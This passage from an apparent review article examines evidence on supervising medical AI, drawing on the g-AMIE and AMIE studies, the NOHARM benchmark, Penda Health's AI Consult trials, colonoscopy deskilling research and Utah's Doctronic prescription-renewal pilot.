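Comparing g-AMIE's notes before and after review is more useful for judging supervision, because the result does not depend on how well the human groups did. Across the three groups, the supervising physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. For g-AMIE's plans, the figure was half. But their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The same supervisors improved the primary care physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten.

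The break-even formula predicts this pattern, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with. But some of the pattern may be a statistical effect, because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second rating, and a list of diagnoses already rated highest can only stay the same or get worse. Supervisors also often shortened g-AMIE's notes by cutting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which could have lowered the rating without affecting the patient's care.

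Other edits were more clearly useful. The supervisors improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, although they tended to worsen its choice of tests. They also consistently corrected false details, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in those of the human groups. In one note, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Supervisors can catch that kind of error by reading the transcript, even if they are no better at diagnosis than the AI. These results suggest that supervisors should concentrate on checking facts and arranging follow-up, and change the diagnosis only for a specific reason.

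The panel judged the supervisor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases, it thought the supervisor had not edited the message appropriately. But the supervisors had no special training for this work and could not question the patient before deciding. In interviews, they asked for more ways to contact patients and escalate care. Supervisors who were trained and could question patients might do considerably better.

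Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier study, and typing is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. g-AMIE's long notes took slightly more time to review than the human groups' notes, and supervisors found the work demanding.

### One hundred patients in Boston

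Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss at the visit. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

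The seven physicians who took turns watching the chats live never used their power to stop one. On three occasions, though, a supervisor spoke to the patient about something in the chat:

- to ask about symptoms and rule out a possible emergency
- to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care
- to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%.

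These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians could read its suggestions before making their own diagnoses. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE could have been counted as correct because it had influenced the clinician. This probably explains only a small part of the result, since AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

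AMIE had not shown its management plans to patients or clinicians. Physicians also compared these plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing the source of each, and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. With only 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference in safety.

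Clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. This makes AMIE's performance more impressive, but AMIE may also have influenced the clinicians' plans. In 57% of survey responses from clinicians who had seen AMIE's transcript or summary, the clinician said it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

### Safety without the supervisor

Every patient in Boston had a supervisor, so there was no unsupervised group to compare them with. No chats were stopped for safety reasons, which is reassuring, but an event that does not occur in 100 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and at a 3% rate, that many visits would mean more than 40 stopped chats.

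The supervisors also made the chats safer even when they didn't stop them, because they spoke with each patient immediately afterwards, before the patient could act on bad advice. Patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed their behaviour, and they would see a clinician within five days. The study therefore cannot show what would have happened to patients who used AMIE alone at home.

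The study also left out many of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. AMIE did not have to send anyone to an emergency department, so its ability to do so with real patients remains untested.

A future study could keep the supervising physician in place to protect patients and still estimate how much harm the supervision prevents. Before the physician spoke, researchers could ask patients what they had understood and what they planned to do next. Other physicians could then judge how many of those plans were unsafe.

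Some services use less intensive supervision. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. ASHABot, which supports community health workers in India, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a response. This takes less staff time than checking every reply, but it works only if the software correctly identifies the questions it cannot answer.

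### Members of the public using chatbots

Without a supervisor, the patient has to notice when the AI has misunderstood or left something out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

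Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

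Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. The chatbots did worse when they relied on what participants told them, mentioning a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which only about a third were relevant, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones.

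Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Two other participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly sent that person to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began.

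### Whether the scripts explain the result

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reasonably object that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms. A person with a sudden, violent headache remembers how it started, but a participant paid £2.25 to read about one may overlook the word "suddenly". A real patient can also answer questions that the script does not cover and has a stronger reason to follow good advice.

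But the control group used the same scripts, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so the scripts alone cannot explain why the chatbot users did worse. The scripts could explain part of the gap, because a participant can compare a script with an NHS web page line by line, whereas a chatbot receives only what the participant types.

Bean and colleagues found stronger evidence against the objection when they repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. The model was also describing someone else's symptoms from a script, yet it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did. The scripts contained enough information, and much of the difficulty lay in how people used the chatbots. The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of how people would do with the same scenarios,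 which is a reason for caution about any medical AI tested only on simulated patients.

The objection also weakens evidence that Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on. In the same reply, they cite AMIE's success with actors, who were also describing scripted symptoms. A better explanation may be that AMIE leads the interview and asks for the details it needs, while the Oxford participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. In Boston, AMIE usually listed the right diagnosis when real patients described their own symptoms, which fits this explanation. But AMIE also used newer models, so its interviewing may not explain all of the difference.

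The Oxford study is therefore good evidence against leaving people to consult a general 2024 chatbot on their own, but weaker evidence against systems that conduct a proper medical interview. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether newer models would help real users more or widen the gap between what the AI can do alone and what people get from using it.

### How often advice could cause severe harm

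An AI system with all the relevant facts can still give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces the NOHARM benchmark, which measures how often this happens. Its cases are based on requests for advice that primary care physicians at Stanford sent to specialists. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out an action the patient needs.

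In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that AMIE used for the first half of the Boston study, advised giving the drug again with precautions.

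That was an error of commission, but more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a supervisor to notice.

The percentages probably overstate the danger in practice. They describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, and the AI model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. But all the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, and real patients will describe their problems in even more varied ways.

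Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better. For someone who cannot see a clinician, imperfect advice may therefore be much better than none, but the comparison does not justify removing a supervisor who is available.

In a randomised study on the same cases, 101 physicians wrote better plans when they had access to GPT-5.4, but they left out many of its good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. The physicians and the AI missed different things, so a supervisor who adds to the AI's plan may help more than one who rewrites it.

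A second AI model can do some of this checking. Advice improved more when a model from a different company reviewed it than when a model reviewed its own work, although the gain depended on the final reviewer being a strong model. A hospital could use such a check to find omissions before a physician sees the plan.

NOHARM's questions come from physicians, who know which facts matter. In a study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests in May and June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so current systems may make fewer severe errors. The systems they tested varied widely, which still matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a supervisor. A supervisor who introduces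 as many errors as she corrects when a system's error rate is 11% would make the worst of those systems safer, but could make the best one less safe unless her own mistakes were much milder than the ones she corrected.

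## Decision support in working clinics

At Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, AI checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual form of supervision. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the officer makes every decision.

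### How AI Consult works

Penda's first version of the tool, in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model also receives Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. It returns one of three signals, on average in under three seconds:

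- a green tick if it finds no concerns
- a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore
- a red pop-up for a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

An officer can acknowledge a red alert and still change nothing.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. After an alert flagged the low haemoglobin, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

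The timing of the alerts mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for an alert mattered too, because officers start to ignore alerts that appear too often. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert but was more lenient about incomplete histories.

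### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 of these visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, after active rollout began |
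|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that officers made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. When errors are this common, even an imperfect checker could do a lot of good, as the break-even formula would predict if applied to an AI checking a professional instead of the other way round.

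The checker was imperfect, and officers could not rely on a green signal to mean that a treatment plan was sound. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the checker's last treatment signal was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green.

The physicians judged written records, and two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so independent confirmation would be useful.

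The median visit was also longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At that rate, officers spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, which is a lot of time in a clinic with a full waiting room.

### Getting officers to act on alerts

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. The software also ran for the officers without the tool, without showing them its alerts, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first the rates were similar, at 35% to 40% of visits, so the alerts were changing very little.

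Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Some of the problems were technical, such as slow replies and red alerts that did not always appear. Some officers also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so the advice came too late to use.

In March, Penda began a more active rollout. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached other officers individually. Managers showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Penda had also been fixing the software, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from the coaching. By the end, though, the officers who left the most alerts unresolved were doing worse again.

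In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software, running out of the clinician's view, had flagged the case. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable and found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

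### The randomised trial

A larger test of patient outcomes followed, funded by the Gates Foundation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in.

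Treatment failure meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of the others (94 of 4,654).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable, since the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence.

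The results for quality of care were better. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records. They did not know which officers had used AI, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

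The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 716 of the 1,000 cases, the panel thought the officer's response was not clinically justified. Only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe and appropriate", so in most of those 716 cases the officer must have failed to make full use of good advice.

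Unlike the active phase of the 2025 study, the trial gave officers no incentives to use AI Consult. It therefore shows the tool's effect when officers are free to ignore it, which may differ from the effect it could have with more coaching.

### Why better decisions may not show in 14 days

Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician doesn't make the best decision. About 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, although the 2025 study suggests that officers without the tool often made treatment errors. Many of those errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, would not stop the patient from recovering within two weeks.

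A rough calculation shows that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI Consult prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, as in 2025, it would have prevented about 340 in the trial. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days, the AI group would have had 17 fewer failures. But Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, or about 47 fewer failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

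Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke years later. If Njeri had sent home the baby with the heart defect, the baby's cold might well have cleared up by day 14, and the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

Good decisions can even make an outcome measure look worse. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the officer gave them inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when all the medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Presumably, some patients wanted an antibiotic and looked elsewhere when the officer refused. A tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to return to a clinic.

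A less favourable explanation is that decisions improved less than the panel's ratings suggest. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they measured specific actions. The panel's ratings instead depended on what officers wrote down, and fuller notes can make the same care look better.

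The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. A small benefit might be enough to justify using the AI, because it cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The four cents do not include training staff or maintaining the software.

### AI and physicians in 461 virtual visits

Against Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study in which AI advised physicians rather than checking their notes. The study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. Software from K Health combined the answers with the medical record and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals.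 A physician then saw the patient by video and decided what to do.

The AI and the physician agreed on every point in 57% of visits. Experienced physicians rated both sets of recommendations in all the visits where the two sets differed and in a sample of the rest.

| Rating | AI's recommendation | Physician's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
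| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI did better mainly because physicians left out tests, departed from guidelines or failed to refer patients for in-person care. Physicians did better when the patient's story changed during the call, when they could see the problem on video, or when the AI recommended an unnecessary trip to an emergency department.

Nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's advice, which they had to scroll down the screen to find, so these ratings do not show that physicians made the advice worse. If they never saw the advice, the study compares AI alone with physicians alone. If they read it and rejected it, many of their inferior decisions came from wrongly overriding the AI.

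The AI also gave no full recommendation in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about a fifth, because it estimated a medium chance that the patient needed an emergency department. The researchers excluded these visits, so the AI's score does not cover some of the cases where a mistake could matter most. Physicians saw these patients as usual, but a clinic without physicians would have to send them elsewhere.

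The raters were employees of K Health, which sponsored the study, and they knew which recommendations came from the AI. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two raters disagreed so widely that a third was needed. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, points out that the paper does not report whether these third reviews favoured the AI or the physicians. The AI's lead of ten percentage points could shrink considerably with independent raters who did not know the source of each recommendation.

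The ratings still give a rough idea of what a supervisor could add. If someone had always chosen the better of the two recommendations, 86% of visits would have had an optimal one, compared with 77% for the AI alone. But in about eight of the 13 visits where the AI's recommendation was potentially harmful, the physician's decision was too. These numbers are small, but they suggest that physicians would have missed many of the AI's most dangerous errors.

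### Whether clinicians lose their skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors often look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software at four Polish centres performed without it.

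In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point drop. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest constant exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused".

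The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI and that the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates. One would expect this if some of those rates had been high by chance.

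A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

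| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors new to the procedure may also improve with practice, which could hide a loss.

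The two research teams also asked different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish design because doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, although Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss of skill.

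AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors. At Penda, the share of visits in which the software's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult and hardly changed among the others. Officers seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. However, Penda did not remove the tool to see whether the improvement lasted, and some officers may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

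On this evidence, deskilling is a plausible risk, but nobody has established how common or lasting it is. Any loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level. A patient whose doctor always has the software may be better off even if the doctor has become worse at working without it.

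### What a loss of skill does to supervision

Suppose the software fails to mark 20 of every 100 adenomas, and the doctor watching the screen normally finds 10 of those 20. If her ability to find them falls by a fifth, about the relative drop in Poland, she will find only 8. Missed adenomas then rise from 10 to 12 per 100, even though the software has not changed.

The clinic might not notice, because its overall detection rate would fall only from 90% to 88% and would probably still be higher than before it adopted the AI. The loss also raises the AI error rate at which her review breaks even.

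The Polish study tested doctors without the software, so it did not directly measure how well they find what the software misses while it is running, which may be a different task. There is some reason to expect the same problem there. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI. Doctors who search less of the image have less chance of spotting an adenoma that the software has not marked.

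If the cause is a habit of searching less, the habit may disappear when the AI is removed, as the Norwegian results suggest. That would help a doctor who goes back to working alone, but not a supervisor, who works with the AI every day.

Some health leaders think medicine can do without certain skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. AI may make some diagnostic skills unnecessary in the same way. But if a hospital relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors, they still need the skills to recognise them.

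## Systems that act without approval of each case

When no professional approves each case, patients depend on limits that people set beforehand and checks they make afterwards. Two American systems come closest to working this way in ordinary care. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions in Utah, and a product from UpDoc adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, with a physician approving every renewal, so its results so far come from supervised AI.

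### The legal waiver in Utah

State and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to prescribe, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains. Utah let Doctronic operate under a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also promises not to discipline clinicians merely because they are named as the prescriber on renewals for patients they never dealt with. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill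 prescriptions?* (2026).

The waiver does not stop patients from suing, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the company says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. The agreement does not seem to require one.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

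### From request to pharmacy

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. Besides controlled substances, the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. However, it includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and spironolactone, for heart failure, even though doctors commonly order regular blood tests for patients on either drug.

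A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient creates an account, verifies her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks why she takes the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
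4. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.

The software must send the case to a Utah-licensed physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, information conflicts, or the patient's answers suggest a complication. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

The three phases of physician review cover the first 250 patients, the next 1,000 and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement counts the 250 patients across all drugs, but Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. If the agreement's count applies, the first phase covers an average of just over one patient per drug.

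### The first five months

Utah published results from the first phase in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe them. A second physician looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing a prescription. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

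| Result | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI referred the case, and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

At least one physician agreed with the AI's recommendation to renew in 97% of cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes this figure and calls the results "very reasonable". But the first physician agreed in only 91% of cases. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the other 655 cases might have found more disagreements.

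Without review, the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted would have gone to the pharmacy. Many might have done no harm, since a missing blood test may come back normal once it is done. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not have known about it either. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

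Utah set a stricter standard for its second pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state includes the same measure but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% rate would fall well short of Legion's first threshold, and the more generous 97% figure would also miss it.

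About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These findings are mildly reassuring about the supervised service, but they cannot show what would happen if renewals went out without approval.

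Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians found some referrals overcautious. The change could spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it could also let through cases that needed a physician, and the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use. If the system approved all 87 overcautious referrals and one in ten of the 193 appropriate ones, the number of patients per 1,000 who get a renewal that a physician would have held back would rise from 22 to about 41.

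### Physicians' objections and the replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The signers argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. They warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

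The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. That answers the board's worry about the first phase only. The board also objected to the planned move to sending out renewals before a physician sees them, and the state's main defence will no longer apply once that happens.

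In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) acknowledged that physicians were still reviewing each case and focused on the later phases. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It also noted that agreement between the AI and physicians does not establish safety, since both may miss the same problem.

Critics also say the software has too little information. Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, as a pharmacist can, according to a comment in Drug Topics (2026). State officials concede much of this criticism in their memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full medical record may also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

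The officials reply that ordinary renewals are often made with no better information. Clinicians covering for a colleague work through queues of refill requests with little review of each patient, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. This is a good answer to anyone who compares the software with an unhurried appointment. But the officials acknowledge that a pharmacist may know the customer, and that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

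The officials considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free video visit, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and ask patients who decline why. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement could shut out some of the people the service is meant to help. The officials also thought a requirement would add little safety, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal, but that level of review ends after the first phase.

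The memorandum proposes more conventional supervision for the riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at around 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. A physician would check these patients periodically, even if nobody approved each refill.

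Doctronic bases its case on the harm to people who run out of medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford the drug, so faster renewals can help only some of these patients. In its three-month update, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

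Which side is right depends partly on what would have happened to each patient without the AI. A patient who would have gone three weeks without blood pressure tablets is probably better off with the AI's renewal, but one whose doctor would have ordered a blood test and found kidney disease is worse off. Agreement rates cannot show how many patients are in each group.

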